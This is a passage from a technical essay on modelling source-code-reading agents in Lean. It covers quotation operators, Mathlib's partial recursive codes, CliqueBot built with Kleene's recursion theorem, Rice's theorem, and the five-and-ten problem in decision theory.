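    (h : ∀ f : Nat → Nat, ∃ c, ∀ x, ∃ k, run c x k = some (f x)) : False :=
  no_quotation run (fun f => Classical.choose (h f)) det
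    (fun f => Classical.choose_spec (h f))
```

Forster proves the same incompatibility in Coq, where choice and function extensionality are optional axioms, and also gives a refutation that doesn't need function extensionality. This refutation assumes a weak form of classical logic (every sequence of true and false values is either always false or not always false) and a weak choice principle (if each number has exactly one suitable truth value, some function returns it). Together they yield a native function that decides the halting problem, and no program computes that function. Lean has both principles. Forster conjectures that classical logic without any choice principle is compatible with the existence form in Coq, because Coq separates existence proofs from functions. The survey leaves this conjecture open, but its results are all machine-checked in Coq.

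### The codes that choice selects

Lean's axiom of choice might seem to offer a way around all this. Lean has functions without a code, but an agent that someone could actually run has one, and choice can select it. With the toy language of expressions from the doubling example, the selection looks like this:

```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def someCode (f : Nat → Nat) : Expr :=
  if h : ∃ e, eval e = f then choose h else .const 0

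example : someCode sumFn = someCode prodFn :=
  inspector_lemma someCode sumFn prodFn fun n => by
    change n + n = 2 * n
    omega
```

If some tree evaluates to `f`, then `someCode f` is such a tree. Lean accepts this definition, and it does not contradict `no_quotation`. One could still build the decider from selected codes, but the decider would have no code, and deriving the contradiction requires one.

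The second half of the listing shows that the selection can't recover a function's source code. `sumFn` doubles a number by addition and `prodFn` by multiplication, yet both get the same tree. Lean's axioms don't determine whether this tree is `sumCode`, `prodCode` or one of the infinitely many other trees that double a number. Always selecting the code with the smallest Gödel number would settle which tree it is, but each function would still get only one code, regardless of which program its author wrote.

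Selected codes therefore don't change the results of the test cases. A CliqueBot that compares its own selected code with its opponent's cooperates with every program that behaves as it does, just like the native `cliqueFn`. DupocBot would receive the same code for CooperateBot and for the worrier, which searches for a proof of 0 = 1 before cooperating, so it could no longer treat the two differently.

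### Pédrot's quotation operator

Giving up function extensionality does not by itself provide a quotation function, and for a long time nobody knew whether Martin-Löf type theory could consistently contain one. *When Proofs Meet Programs*, a commentary on the eventual solution, explains why one might expect that it could. We can see from outside the theory that every function on the natural numbers definable in it is computable, so the open question was whether the theory could contain this fact as a theorem. Yamada had used game semantics to argue that the theory is consistent with Church's thesis, but Pédrot (2024), in *Upon This Quote I Will Build My Church Thesis*, still counted the form with a quotation function as an open problem. The best earlier result that Pédrot cites applies only to a weaker theory, which lacks the rule for replacing an expression inside a function body with another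 that computes to the same thing.

Pédrot's solution adds three operators to the theory. The first takes a function and returns its code. The second takes a function and an input and returns the number of steps the code needs on that input. The third returns a proof that the code, run for that many steps, gives the function's output. These operators allow a short proof of the quotation form of Church's thesis. The hard part is proving that the extended theory is consistent, that every computation in it terminates, and that every natural-number expression without free variables computes to a numeral. Pédrot's proofs of these properties are machine-checked in Coq, but they assume as an axiom that a suitable `run` function exists inside the theory. Pédrot considers this obvious on paper but extremely laborious to formalize.

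Two design decisions make it work. The operators compute only when their arguments contain no free variables. In a theorem about every function `f`, the code of `f` is an unevaluated symbol, though the third operator still guarantees that it computes `f`. The other decision concerns which code to return. The theory treats two expressions as interchangeable if they compute to the same thing, so the operator must return the same number for both. Pédrot's operator first evaluates the function as far as possible, even inside its body, and then returns the Gödel code of the result, called the normal form. (It also strips out type annotations and redundant wrappers such as `fun x => f x`.)

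In this theory, one can inspect the code of native functions. With Lean's definitions of addition and multiplication, `n + n` does not compute to the same expression as `n * 2` or `2 * n` while `n` is a variable. The two doubling functions `sumFn` and `prodFn` would have different codes, so one could prove the functions unequal even though their outputs always agree.

But the code belongs to the normal form, and evaluation erases much of what a programmer wrote. `n + n + 0` computes to `n + n`, so the two have the same code, and no inspector in the theory can measure the length of the original program. The step count also applies to the normal form. The worrier's search for a proof of 0 = 1 does not involve its opponent, so evaluation completes the search in advance and leaves a function that cooperates immediately. Even in Pédrot's theory, a native worrier and a native CooperateBot therefore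 have the same code. Quotation reveals more about a function than its outputs do, but a CliqueBot that rejects every rewriting still needs its opponent's original text as data.

Lean cannot adopt the operators, since the quotation form contradicts function extensionality and, as Pédrot notes, classical logic too. Mathlib uses both throughout.

### Lean's own syntax trees

Lean the program, as opposed to Lean's logic, has the syntax of every definition at hand. Users can write metaprograms, which are programs that read or produce Lean code; tactics are the most familiar kind. They handle code as values of `Lean.Expr`, an inductive type with twelve constructors for variables, constants, function application and so on. This metaprogram looks up a definition and returns its body:

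```lean
import Lean

def bodyOf (name : Lean.Name) : Lean.CoreM Lean.Expr := do
  return (← Lean.getConstInfo name).value!
```

`Lean.CoreM` marks a program that can read Lean's current table of definitions. Running `bodyOf` on the names `sumFn` and `prodFn` returns two different trees. This does not conflict with the inspector lemma, because `bodyOf` takes a name as input, and the two names differ even though the functions they refer to are equal.

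The values of `Lean.Expr`, an ordinary type, are expression trees, and Lean can prove that two of them differ. But its logic has no evaluator that maps a tree to the function it stands for, so it has no theorem that the tree from `bodyOf` computes `sumFn`. Authors can prove such links, called adequacy theorems, only for a language whose evaluator they have defined, and they cannot define one for all of Lean. `Lean.Expr` covers the whole language, including proofs, so an evaluator that gave every well-typed tree its intended meaning would let Lean prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can do that only if it is inconsistent.

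In the second answer to the forum user's 2022 question, bots receive each other's declarations. A bot builds the `Lean.Expr` for the statement that its opponent cooperates and tries the simplest possible proof, `rfl`. It then calls a function `checkProof`, with a time limit, and cooperates if the proof passes. The answer leaves `checkProof` blank. Someone first had to write a type checker in pure Lean functions, because Lean 4's reference checker was a C++ program whose workings are not accessible in Lean's logic.

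*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) presents such a checker. It can check all of Mathlib and its dependencies in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the C++ kernel. Like `checkProof`, it has a limit, a fuel parameter of 1,000 that bounds the depth of certain recursive calls. Lean requires a reason to believe that a function terminates, and without fuel there would be none, because evaluation of some expressions in Lean's type theory never ends.

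The checker can now fill the blank in the forum answer, but a theorem about a bot that uses it also needs a proof that whatever the checker accepts follows from Lean's rules. Carneiro has proved this for the checker's four central functions, which infer types, simplify expressions and compare them. The proof does not yet cover inductive types or the addition of new definitions. `Action` is an inductive type, so even the statement that an opponent returns C lies outside the verified part. The proof also assumes an axiom about how Lean stores variable numbers. Carneiro describes this axiom as unsound, though the inputs that would violate it never arise in practice.

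The forum user had considered a Coq implementation inside Coq. The MetaRocq project is building one, and Carneiro reports that it is ahead on theory but cannot yet check Rocq's standard library.

Finishing these proofs would not be enough for the bot to conclude that its opponent cooperates. If a fully verified checker accepts a proof that the opponent cooperates, it follows only that the statement can be derived from Lean's rules. The conclusion also requires knowing that everything derivable from those rules is true, which Lean cannot prove about itself, again because of Gödel's theorem. This obstacle disappears if the bots use a smaller language. Lean can define an evaluator for such a language and prove that a suitable proof system for it is sound, as it did for the one that Duclaux and colleagues built.

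## Agents as codes in Mathlib

Mathlib has a small programming language of this kind, with an evaluator, a Gödel numbering and a theorem that lets a program use its own number. Carneiro (2019), in *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*, introduced the language to prove classical results such as the undecidability of the halting problem. One can also write CliqueBot in this language and prove that it treats two programs differently even though they give the same output on every input.

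Carneiro used Stephen Kleene's partial recursive functions instead of Turing machines because Turing machines require tedious encoding. Every program takes one natural number and, if it halts, returns one. A program that needs two arguments receives them packed into a single number by the function `Nat.pair`, which sends *a* and *b* to *b*² + *a* if *a* < *b*, and to *a*² + *a* + *b* otherwise, so `Nat.pair 2 3` is 11. Every number encodes exactly one pair. Carneiro found that one argument plus pairing made the definitions much simpler than the usual textbook ones, which allow any number of arguments.

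The type `Nat.Partrec.Code` has eight constructors:

| Code | Output |
|---|---|
| `zero` | 0, on every input |
| `succ` | the input plus 1 |
| `left` | the first component of the pair that the input encodes |
| `right` | the second component of that pair |
| `pair f g` | the number that encodes the outputs of `f` and `g` as a pair |
| `comp f g` | the output of `f` on the output of `g` |
| `prec f g` | on the pair of *a* and *m*: start with the output of `f` on *a*, then apply `g` *m* times, each time to *a*, the number of rounds completed and the latest result |
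| `rfind' f` | on the pair of *a* and *m*: the least *i* ≥ *m* for which `f` returns 0 on the pair of *a* and *i* |

The language has no constructor for addition, so even doubling a number takes a loop:

```lean
import Mathlib
open Nat.Partrec (Code)
open Encodable (encode)

def doubleCode : Code :=
  .comp (.prec .zero (.comp .succ (.comp .succ (.comp .right .right))))
    (.pair .zero .id)
```

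`Code.id`, short for `pair left right`, returns its input unchanged. The last line turns the input *n* into the pair of 0 and *n*. The loop then starts from 0 and adds 2 to the latest result *n* times.

### Every number is a program

Mathlib's *Gödel Numbering for Partial Recursive Functions* assigns the numbers 0 to 3 to `zero`, `succ`, `left` and `right`. If the codes `f` and `g` have numbers *m* and *n*, and *p* is `Nat.pair m n`, then `pair f g` has the number 4*p* + 4, `prec f g` has 4*p* + 5, `comp f g` has 4*p* + 6 and `rfind' f` has 4*m* + 7. From 4 upwards, the remainder on division by 4 identifies the constructor, so every natural number is the number of exactly one code. An agent that receives its opponent's source code as a number therefore never has to handle an invalid one.

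Both players must use the same numbering. The program `comp succ succ`, which adds 2, has the number 18 in Mathlib. In Carneiro's paper, the offsets of `comp` and `prec` are swapped, so the same program has the number 17, which Mathlib assigns to `prec succ succ`. Mathlib avoids such mix-ups by attaching one encoding to each type, under the name `encode`.

A numbering could also encode uncomputable information. Carneiro points out that if halting programs had even numbers and all others had odd ones, the halting problem would be trivial. Mathlib's numbering cannot encode such information, because Carneiro proved that every constructor is primitive recursive in it, which means that a program with loops of predetermined length can compute a code's number from the numbers of its parts. If parity revealed halting, an algorithm could decide whether a program halts by computing its number and checking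 whether it is even, but no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

The drawback of this simplicity is that everything an agent uses must be encoded as a number, and these numbers grow fast. The program `Code.const n`, which always returns *n*, composes *n* copies of `succ` with `zero`. `const 1` is encoded as 14, `const 2` as 794 and `const 3` as 2,521,754. The pairing function roughly squares the larger of its arguments, so the number for `const 10` has 896 digits. Carneiro warns that the encoding of lists grows super-exponentially with their length. Types also no longer prevent mix-ups, since the input 18 might be a program that adds 2 or the current round of a repeated game. The purpose-built agent languages avoid some of this encoding.

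### Running a code

A search with `rfind'` may never end, whereas a Lean function always returns a value. Carneiro therefore made `eval` a partial function, with the type `Code → ℕ →. ℕ`. The dotted arrow means that `c.eval n` has type `Part ℕ`. A value of this type consists of a proposition, here that `c` halts on `n`, and a function that returns the output when given a proof of that proposition. `Part.some 5` is a computation that halts with 5, and `x ∈ c.eval n` means that `c` halts on `n` with output `x`. Lean can run a program once someone has proved that it halts, because the proof guarantees that the search will end.

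An agent that simulates its opponent usually needs an answer even if the opponent never halts. For this there is `evaln`, which takes fuel `k` and returns `some x` or `none`, like `run` in the previous section. Two theorems connect it to `eval`:

```lean
example (k n x : ℕ) (c : Code) :
    x ∈ Code.evaln k c n → x ∈ c.eval n := Code.evaln_sound
example (n x : ℕ) (c : Code) :
    x ∈ c.eval n ↔ ∃ k, x ∈ Code.evaln k c n := Code.evaln_complete
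```

Mathlib proves that any answer `evaln` gives is correct (`evaln_sound`), that `evaln` finds every answer that exists if the fuel `k` is large enough (`evaln_complete`), and that increasing `k` never loses an answer (`evaln_mono`).

Whenever `evaln` enters a part of the program, it checks that the input to that part is less than `k`, and returns `none` if it isn't. The fuel `k` drops by one only when `prec` or `rfind'` repeats itself, so it does not count steps. Other recursive calls don't need to use fuel because they are on smaller trees and must end anyway. Carneiro limited the inputs to help prove that `evaln` is itself primitive recursive. With `k` and the program fixed, only finitely many inputs can produce an answer, so a finite list can store all the results, and the proof uses such lists.

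The bound `k` is a poor measure of running time. A million copies of `zero` chained together with `comp` run on input 0 with `k = 1`, while a single `left` on the input 1,000,000 needs `k = 1000001`. An agent's input is its opponent's number, so the agent needs more fuel than that number even if it ignores its opponent. For example, `const 1`, which always returns 1, runs out of fuel against `const 3` if `k` is a million. The predictor in the earlier variant of Newcomb's problem ran an agent for at most a million steps, so `evaln 1000000` does not model it. To state that problem faithfully, an author has to write a separate evaluator that counts steps.

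### Programs that run other programs

The evaluator can also run inside the language. To compute `c.eval n`, a program can try `evaln` with `k` = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it gets an answer. Carneiro concludes that `eval` is a universal partial recursive function. A single code can therefore run any code whose number it receives, which lets an agent simulate its opponent.

The loop `prec` computes each result before it starts the next round, even if the next round ignores that result. An if-then-else built from `prec` therefore runs one particular branch regardless of the condition. If that branch contains an unbounded simulation of the opponent, the agent can hang even when the condition selects the other branch. Carneiro avoids this by using the condition to select the number of a code, which always succeeds, and then running only the selected code. This is now the theorem `Partrec.cond`,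 which an author can use without knowing about the problem.

Codes can also run in parallel. Suppose an agent searches for evidence that its opponent cooperates and for evidence that the opponent defects, and either search might never end. If each search is a code, the agent can run both with a little fuel, then with more, and take the first answer. A value of type `Part ℕ` has no steps to interleave, and Carneiro notes that `Part` allows no such operation in constructive logic.

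Another operation builds an argument into a program. It is the content of the s-m-n theorem:

```lean
example : ∃ f : Code → ℕ → Code, Computable₂ f ∧
    ∀ c n x, (f c n).eval x = c.eval (Nat.pair n x) := Code.smn
```

If a program `c` expects a pair, Mathlib's `curry` function computes a new program that supplies a given number `n` as the first component. The new program, `c.curry n`, is the tree `comp c (pair (const n) id)`. An author could use `curry` to build a particular search budget into an agent.

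### What exists_code leaves open

Besides the syntax type, Mathlib has a predicate on native partial functions, `Nat.Partrec f`, which means that `f` is partial recursive. The theorem `exists_code` connects the two:

```lean
example {f : ℕ →. ℕ} :
    Nat.Partrec f ↔ ∃ c : Code, c.eval = f := Code.exists_code
```

A partial function is partial recursive if and only if some code computes it. A proof that doubling is computable therefore shows that a code for doubling exists, but showing that `doubleCode` is one takes a separate proof. Infinitely many codes compute doubling, because `comp id doubleCode` also doubles, and so does each further composition with `id`. Extracting a code with the axiom of choice yields an unspecified one of these, like the selected codes of the previous section. If an opponent reads an agent's source code, the agent's author has to write that code and prove what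 it does.

How much the theorem covers also depends on whether every function a program can compute is partial recursive. According to textbooks, the partial recursive functions are exactly those that Turing machines compute. Mathlib defines both notions, but it had no theorem linking them when Morrison set the equivalence for total functions as a challenge in *General recursive equals Turing computable*. Three AI systems proved it within weeks: ByteDance's Seed Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle on June 22, 2026, and Tau on July 1.

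Since Carneiro's paper, Mathlib has also gained the predicate `RecursiveIn`, listed by the search engine Loogle, for functions that are computable with oracles. An oracle is a given function that a program may consult even if no program computes it. Like `Nat.Partrec`, `RecursiveIn` describes native functions, so it does not by itself give an agent with an oracle a text for others to read.

### Programs that use their own number

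CliqueBot must compare its opponent's number with its own. It cannot simply contain its own number as a constant, because a code's number is always larger than the numbers of its parts. Two fixed-point theorems get around this:

```lean
example {f : Code → Code} (hf : Computable f) :
    ∃ c : Code, (f c).eval = c.eval := Code.fixed_point hf
example {f : Code → ℕ →. ℕ} (hf : Partrec₂ f) :
    ∃ c : Code, c.eval = f c := Code.fixed_point₂ hf
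```

In `fixed_point`, `f` is any computable function that rewrites programs, and the theorem provides a program that behaves the same before and after the rewriting. In `fixed_point₂`, `f` is a rule that specifies what a program with text `c` should do on each input. If the rule is partial recursive, some program follows the rule with its own text as `c`. Mathlib labels `fixed_point₂` Kleene's second recursion theorem.

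Carneiro's proof of `fixed_point` builds the program in three steps:

1. Let *G* be a code that takes a pair of *x* and *n*, runs program number *x* on the input *x*, treats the output as the number of another program, and runs that program on *n*.
2. Let *H* be a code that takes *x* and returns the number of `f (G.curry x)`.
3. Let *c* be `G.curry h`, where *h* is the number of *H*.

On input *n*, *c* runs *G* on the pair (*h*, *n*). *G* first runs *H* on *h*, which returns the number of `f (G.curry h)`, that is, of `f c`. *G* then runs `f c` on *n*, so *c* and `f c` behave the same on every input. For `fixed_point₂`, let *R* be a code for the rule, which takes a program's number and an input as a pair. The rewriting that sends `c` to `R.curry (encode c)` builds a program's number into *R*, and a fixed point of this rewriting follows the rule.

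Both theorems guarantee equal behaviour, not equal text. If `f` wraps a program in `id`, every program satisfies `(f c).eval = c.eval`, but none satisfies `f c = c`, because a finite tree cannot contain itself. If `f c` is `comp succ c`, a fixed point's output would have to be one more than itself, so the only fixed points are programs that never halt on any input. An agent whose rule is to do the opposite of what it does also exists as a code, but it never returns an action. No native function that always returns an action could follow this rule.

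For other rules, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent does. For example, an agent might run its opponent on the agent's own number and copy the result. When this agent meets itself, the theorem yields only that `c.eval (encode c)` equals itself. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that avoid endless simulation by skipping the simulation step with a small probability ε. Mathlib's codes are deterministic, so they would need random numbers in their input to do this.

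### CliqueBot against its double

CliqueBot's rule returns 1 (cooperate) if the opponent's number is its own, and 0 (defect) otherwise:

```lean
def cliqueRule (me : Code) (opp : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  if opp = encode me then 1 else 0

theorem cliqueRule_computable : Computable₂ cliqueRule := by
  have h : Primrec fun p : Code × ℕ => cliqueRule p.1 p.2 :=
    Primrec.ite
      (Primrec.eq.comp Primrec.snd (Primrec.encode.comp Primrec.fst))
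      (Primrec.const 1) (Primrec.const 0)
  exact h.to_comp

theorem exists_clique :
    ∃ c : Code, ∀ n, c.eval n = Part.some (cliqueRule c n) := by
  obtain ⟨c, hc⟩ := Code.fixed_point₂ cliqueRule_computable.partrec₂
  exact ⟨c, fun n => congrFun hc n⟩
```

The middle theorem is needed because `fixed_point₂` accepts only computable rules. Its proof builds the rule from an if-then-else, an equality test, the encoding and two constants, all of which Mathlib's *The primitive recursive functions* covers. More complicated rules need much longer proofs of this kind. The last theorem proves that there is a code `c` that returns 1 on its own number and 0 on every other number.

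Now let `d` be `comp id c`. It runs `c` and passes the result through the program that changes nothing.

```lean
theorem clique_and_double : ∃ c d : Code,
    (∀ n, d.eval n = c.eval n) ∧ d ≠ c ∧
    c.eval (encode c) = Part.some 1 ∧      -- c cooperates with c
    c.eval (encode d) = Part.some 0 ∧      -- c defects against d
    d.eval (encode c) = Part.some 1 := by  -- d cooperates with c
  obtain ⟨c, hc⟩ := exists_clique
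  have same : ∀ n, (Code.comp Code.id c).eval n = c.eval n := fun n => by
    change (c.eval n).bind (Code.eval Code.id) = c.eval n
    rw [hc n, Part.bind_some, Code.eval_id]
  have ne : Code.comp Code.id c ≠ c := fun h => by
    have size := congrArg sizeOf h
    rw [Code.comp.sizeOf_spec] at size
    omega
  refine ⟨c, Code.comp Code.id c, same, ne, ?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · simp [hc, cliqueRule]
  · simp [hc, cliqueRule, ne]
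  · simp [same, hc, cliqueRule]
```

The step `same` proves that the two programs give the same output on every input, and `ne` proves that they are different trees, because `d` has more nodes. When they play each other, `c` receives the number of `d`, which is not its own, and defects. `d` receives the number of `c`, gives the same output `c` would, and cooperates. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the first section, `c` gets 3 and `d` gets 0. Two copies of `d` defect against each other, because `d` cooperates only when it receives the number of `c`.

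No native function on behaviours can reproduce the answers that `c` gives, because it would have to return 1 for `c.eval` and 0 for `d.eval`. These are equal by function extensionality, although the codes `c` and `d` are distinct. Fuel doesn't distinguish `c` from `d` either, since `evaln` gives the same result for both on every input and with any amount of fuel, even though `d` does more work.

The usual complaint about CliqueBot is that it defects against slightly different CliqueBots. Two such programs also behave differently, because each returns 1 on its own number and 0 on the other's. A native inspector could therefore tell them apart by their outputs, which is impossible with `c` and `d`.

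The code `c` is too large to run in the form that Carneiro's proof gives it. It contains `const h`, a chain of *h* copies of `succ`, where *h* is the number of the program *H*. *H* is far bigger than `const 10`, whose number already has 896 digits, so the chain has vastly more nodes than the observable universe has atoms. The chain is this long because of how the language writes constants. Practical programming languages store text compactly, and *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) bases working transpilers, programs that translate source code into other source code, on a proof of the same theorem. The paper also covers a version of the theorem for several programs at once, which could be used to build a clique whose members have different texts and recognise one another.

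### Rice's theorem

It would be natural to repair CliqueBot by making it cooperate with every program that behaves as it does. The native `cliqueFn` did this, at the cost of being noncomputable. Rice's theorem shows that no code can do it and always answer. Mathlib's *Computability theory and the halting problem* has two versions:

```lean
example (C : Set (ℕ →. ℕ)) (dec : ComputablePred fun c : Code => c.eval ∈ C) :
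    ∀ f g, Nat.Partrec f → Nat.Partrec g → f ∈ C → g ∈ C :=
  fun _ _ pf pg => ComputablePred.rice C dec pf pg

example (C : Set Code)
    (H : ∀ a b : Code, a.eval = b.eval → (a ∈ C ↔ b ∈ C)) :
    (ComputablePred fun c => c ∈ C) ↔ C = ∅ ∨ C = Set.univ :=
  ComputablePred.rice₂ C H
```

`ComputablePred` means that some program always halts and correctly decides whether the property holds. In the first version, `C` is a set of behaviours. If a program can decide, for any code, whether that code's behaviour belongs to `C`, then `C` contains either every partial recursive function or none. In the second version, `C` is a set of codes, and two codes with the same behaviour are either both in `C` or both outside it. Such a set is decidable only if it is empty or contains every code.

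Carneiro's proof uses the same self-reference as CliqueBot. Suppose a program could decide membership in `C`, where `f` is in `C` and `g` is not. By `fixed_point₂`, some program applies this test to its own code, then behaves like `g` if the test puts it in `C` and like `f` otherwise. Either way, the test misclassifies that program.

A code that halts on every input and cooperates exactly with the programs that behave as it does would decide whether a program has that behaviour. Rice's theorem would then imply that all partial recursive functions are equal, which is false. So no code implements the repaired CliqueBot.

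The second version, `rice₂`, applies to any agent, written as a code, that answers every opponent, cooperates with at least one and defects against at least one. The set of opponents with which such an agent cooperates is decidable, and it is neither empty nor the set of all codes. By `rice₂`, the agent must therefore cooperate with some code and defect against another that does the same thing on every input. CliqueBot does this by design, but the result also covers agents that are meant to respond only to behaviour, such as one that simulates its opponent with limited fuel, or a DupocBot written as a code.

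An agent can avoid this if it is allowed to run forever. A program that simulates its opponent without a fuel limit and copies the result treats programs with the same behaviour alike, but it never answers an opponent that doesn't halt. The theorem also assumes that every code is a possible opponent. In a smaller language, where programs always halt and have only finitely many possible inputs, an agent can run its opponent on every input and respond only to the resulting table.

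## Counterfactual surgery on the agent's output

Suppose an agent may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it takes the five. This is a mistake, because by taking the ten it would have got ten dollars. That judgement rests on counterfactual surgery: one changes the agent's output inside a description of the world, holds the rest fixed and works out what follows. In Lean, the simplest description consists of closed native definitions, meaning definitions without inputs:

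```lean
inductive Bill where | five | ten
  deriving DecidableEq

def dollars : Bill → Nat
  | .five => 5
  | .ten  => 10

def agent : Bill := .five
def world : Nat := dollars agent
```

The `deriving` line makes Lean generate an equality test for bills. `world` is the agent's payoff, and it computes to 5. One might hope to express the counterfactual as `agent = .ten → world = 10`, where the arrow means "implies". Lean proves this, but it also proves the same statement with any other number in place of 10:

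```lean
theorem vacuous (u : Nat) : agent = .ten → world = u :=
  fun h => absurd h (by decide)
```

In Lean, a proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the premise into a proof of the conclusion. Since `agent` computes to `.five`, the premise `agent = .ten` has no proofs, so the function never has to return anything and the implication is vacuously true. We can therefore prove both that the agent gets nothing if it takes the ten and that it gets a million dollars if it takes the ten. These statements don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that the agent does not take the ten.

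Conditional probabilities leave the same gap. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that an agent certain that it will take the five assigns probability 0 to taking the ten. The probability of any payoff given that it takes the ten is then 0/0, which is undefined. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for multi-agent learning, fills the gap by giving the agent beliefs about other universes. When the agent contemplates an action it never takes, it infers that it is in a universe other than the actual one. What it expects from the action then depends on how likely it thinks each of these other universes is.

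### The five-and-ten problem

A person can disregard an implication like `vacuous`, but an agent that uses such implications to make its choice may not be able to. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes such an agent. It consists of a program `agent()`, which is called by a second program, `world()`, that returns a payoff. Neither program takes inputs, and the agent has the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some length, of statements of the form "`agent() = A` implies `world() = U`", picks the largest U it has found and returns the corresponding A.

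All but one of the premises are false, so most of these implications are vacuously true. Slepnev argued that this does no harm. If the agent could refute the premise that it takes some action, it could also prove that the action leads to an arbitrarily high payoff. It would then take the action, making the premise true, but a sound proof system cannot refute a true statement. So as long as the proof search allows the few extra steps needed to derive that payoff, the agent never refutes any of the premises, and in simple worlds it finds only the sensible implications.

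This protection depends on how the agent uses its proofs. In the version of the five-and-ten problem in *Embedded Agency*, the payoff is the amount taken, and a program *A* searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if *A* returns 5, the payoff is *x*, and if *A* returns 10, the payoff is *y*". *A* returns 5 if it finds a proof with *x* > *y*, and 10 otherwise. If the search is long enough, *A* always takes the five, although one would expect the search to fail and *A* to take the ten.

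The proof uses Löb's theorem: if a proof system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that the payoff is 5 if *A* returns 5, and 0 if *A* returns 10.

1. Suppose *P* is provable. Then *A* finds a proof with *x* > *y* and returns 5.
2. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is true as well, because *A* does not return 10.
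3. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. *A* finds a proof and takes the five.

The second half of *P* is the theorem `vacuous` with *u* = 0. Everything *A* proves is true, and *A* has perfect knowledge of itself and the world, but it still goes wrong because it treats an ordinary implication as a statement about what would happen. A comment under Slepnev's post makes a similar point about probabilities. Suppose the payoff is 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An agent might be 99% sure that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. It takes action 2, and both implications turn out to be true.

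An agent could instead look for short proofs first. In this example it would take the ten, since the proofs that each bill pays its face value are very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with discovering the problem, shows why this isn't reliable. If the part of the world program that pays out the ten contains a long calculation, the proof that the ten pays its face value has to work through it. The spurious proof relies on the agent not taking the ten, so it can skip the calculation and can therefore be shorter.

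Another fix, the chicken rule, makes an agent take any action that it proves it won't take, so a sound proof system can never rule out an action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes it as the proof-based counterpart of epsilon exploration, in which an agent takes every action with some small probability and learns from the results. Exploration can mislead the agent, though. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an employer who can read an applicant's source code wants a security guard who won't steal. The employer may be unable to foresee a theft caused by random exploration, or may see no point in punishing it. The agent would then learn that stealing is worthwhile, although a guard who stole routinely would never be hired.

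### Slots for the agent

None of this troubles a person who models the problem from outside, because that person can make the world a function of the agent:

```lean
def worldOf (a : Bill) : Nat := dollars a

example : worldOf agent = 5  := rfl
example : worldOf .ten  = 10 := rfl
example (a : Bill) (h : a = .ten) : worldOf a = 10 := by subst h; rfl
```

The second example applies the world to a different agent instead of assuming that `agent` takes the ten, so it has no false premise. The last example restores the implication, but for an arbitrary agent `a`. Only 10 works here, because `a` could be `.ten`, and any other number would then make the statement false.

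Causal decision theory performs the same operation on a causal graph, whose nodes stand for events and whose arrows stand for causal influence. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the procedure as finding the node for the agent's action, cutting the arrows that lead into it, setting its value and following the consequences. The input `a` of `worldOf` is such a node with its incoming arrows already cut. A comment in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* likewise observes that one proposed fix for proof-searching agents works by leaving the agent's source code out of the axioms, which separates the decision process from everything else.

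If an agent responds to several inputs, surgery can change one response and leave the others alone. Mathlib's `Function.update f x v` is the function that returns `v` on the input `x` and agrees with `f` everywhere else. Suppose the agent faces the same two bills on Monday and on Tuesday:

```lean
inductive Day where | monday | tuesday
  deriving DecidableEq

def habit : Day → Bill := fun _ => .five
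def week (a : Day → Bill) : Nat := dollars (a .monday) + dollars (a .tuesday)

example : week habit = 10 := rfl
example : week (Function.update habit .tuesday .ten) = 15 := by
  simp [week, habit, dollars]
```

The altered agent takes the five on Monday and the ten on Tuesday. `Function.update` can make this change without the agent's source code. It needs only the agent's behaviour and an equality test for its inputs, so a shallow embedding handles it well.

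All of this assumes that the modeller has marked every place where the world depends on the agent. Suppose a host adds 100 dollars if a forecaster predicts that the agent will take the five. The forecaster uses a program that looks nothing like the agent's but gives the same output. A multiplication stands in for its calculations:

```lean
def forecast : Bill := if 6 * 7 = 42 then .five else .ten
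def bonus (b : Bill) : Nat := if b = .five then 100 else 0

def oneSlot  (a : Bill) : Nat := bonus forecast + dollars a
def twoSlots (a : Bill) : Nat := bonus a + dollars a

example : oneSlot agent = 105 ∧ twoSlots agent = 105 := by decide
example : oneSlot .ten  = 110 ∧ twoSlots .ten  = 10  := by decide
```

Both functions give the actual agent 105 dollars, but they give different amounts for the alternative. Under `oneSlot`, the agent would have got 110 dollars by taking the ten, so taking the five was a mistake. Under `twoSlots`, the forecaster would have foreseen that choice and the agent would have got 10 dollars, so taking the five was right. This is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. The closed definition `bonus forecast + dollars agent` computes to 105 and fits both functions, so Lean gives the modeller no basis for choosing between them.

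*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) gives an example of the same problem in Python-like code. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the world program takes the agent's action as a parameter, while a separate program, `agent2()`, computes the prediction. The prediction depends on the agent as much as the action does, but the parameter makes the action look like the only thing the agent controls. A commenter asked why one shouldn't replace each call to the agent with every possible action in turn and pick the best. The reply pointed to `agent2()`, which such a replacement would miss.

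Besides a copy of the agent, a slot can miss side effects of the agent's computation. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. If the modeller replaces the agent's output with the constant "ten", the model no longer includes the heat from computing that output. According to *Embedded Agency*, dividing the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole for the agent "is most of the work".

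### A world with an agent leaf

A deep embedding writes the world as a tree, in which the places that depend on the agent are visible as leaves. This small language has a leaf for the agent, constants and a conditional:

```lean
inductive World where
  | agent  : World                           -- what the agent takes
  | const  : Nat → World                     -- a fixed sum
  | ifFive : World → World → World → World   -- test, then, else

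def value : World → Nat
  | .agent        => dollars agent
  | .const k      => k
  | .ifFive c t e => if value c = 5 then value t else value e

def plug (r : World) : World → World
  | .agent        => r
  | .const k      => .const k
  | .ifFive c t e => .ifFive (plug r c) (plug r t) (plug r e)
```

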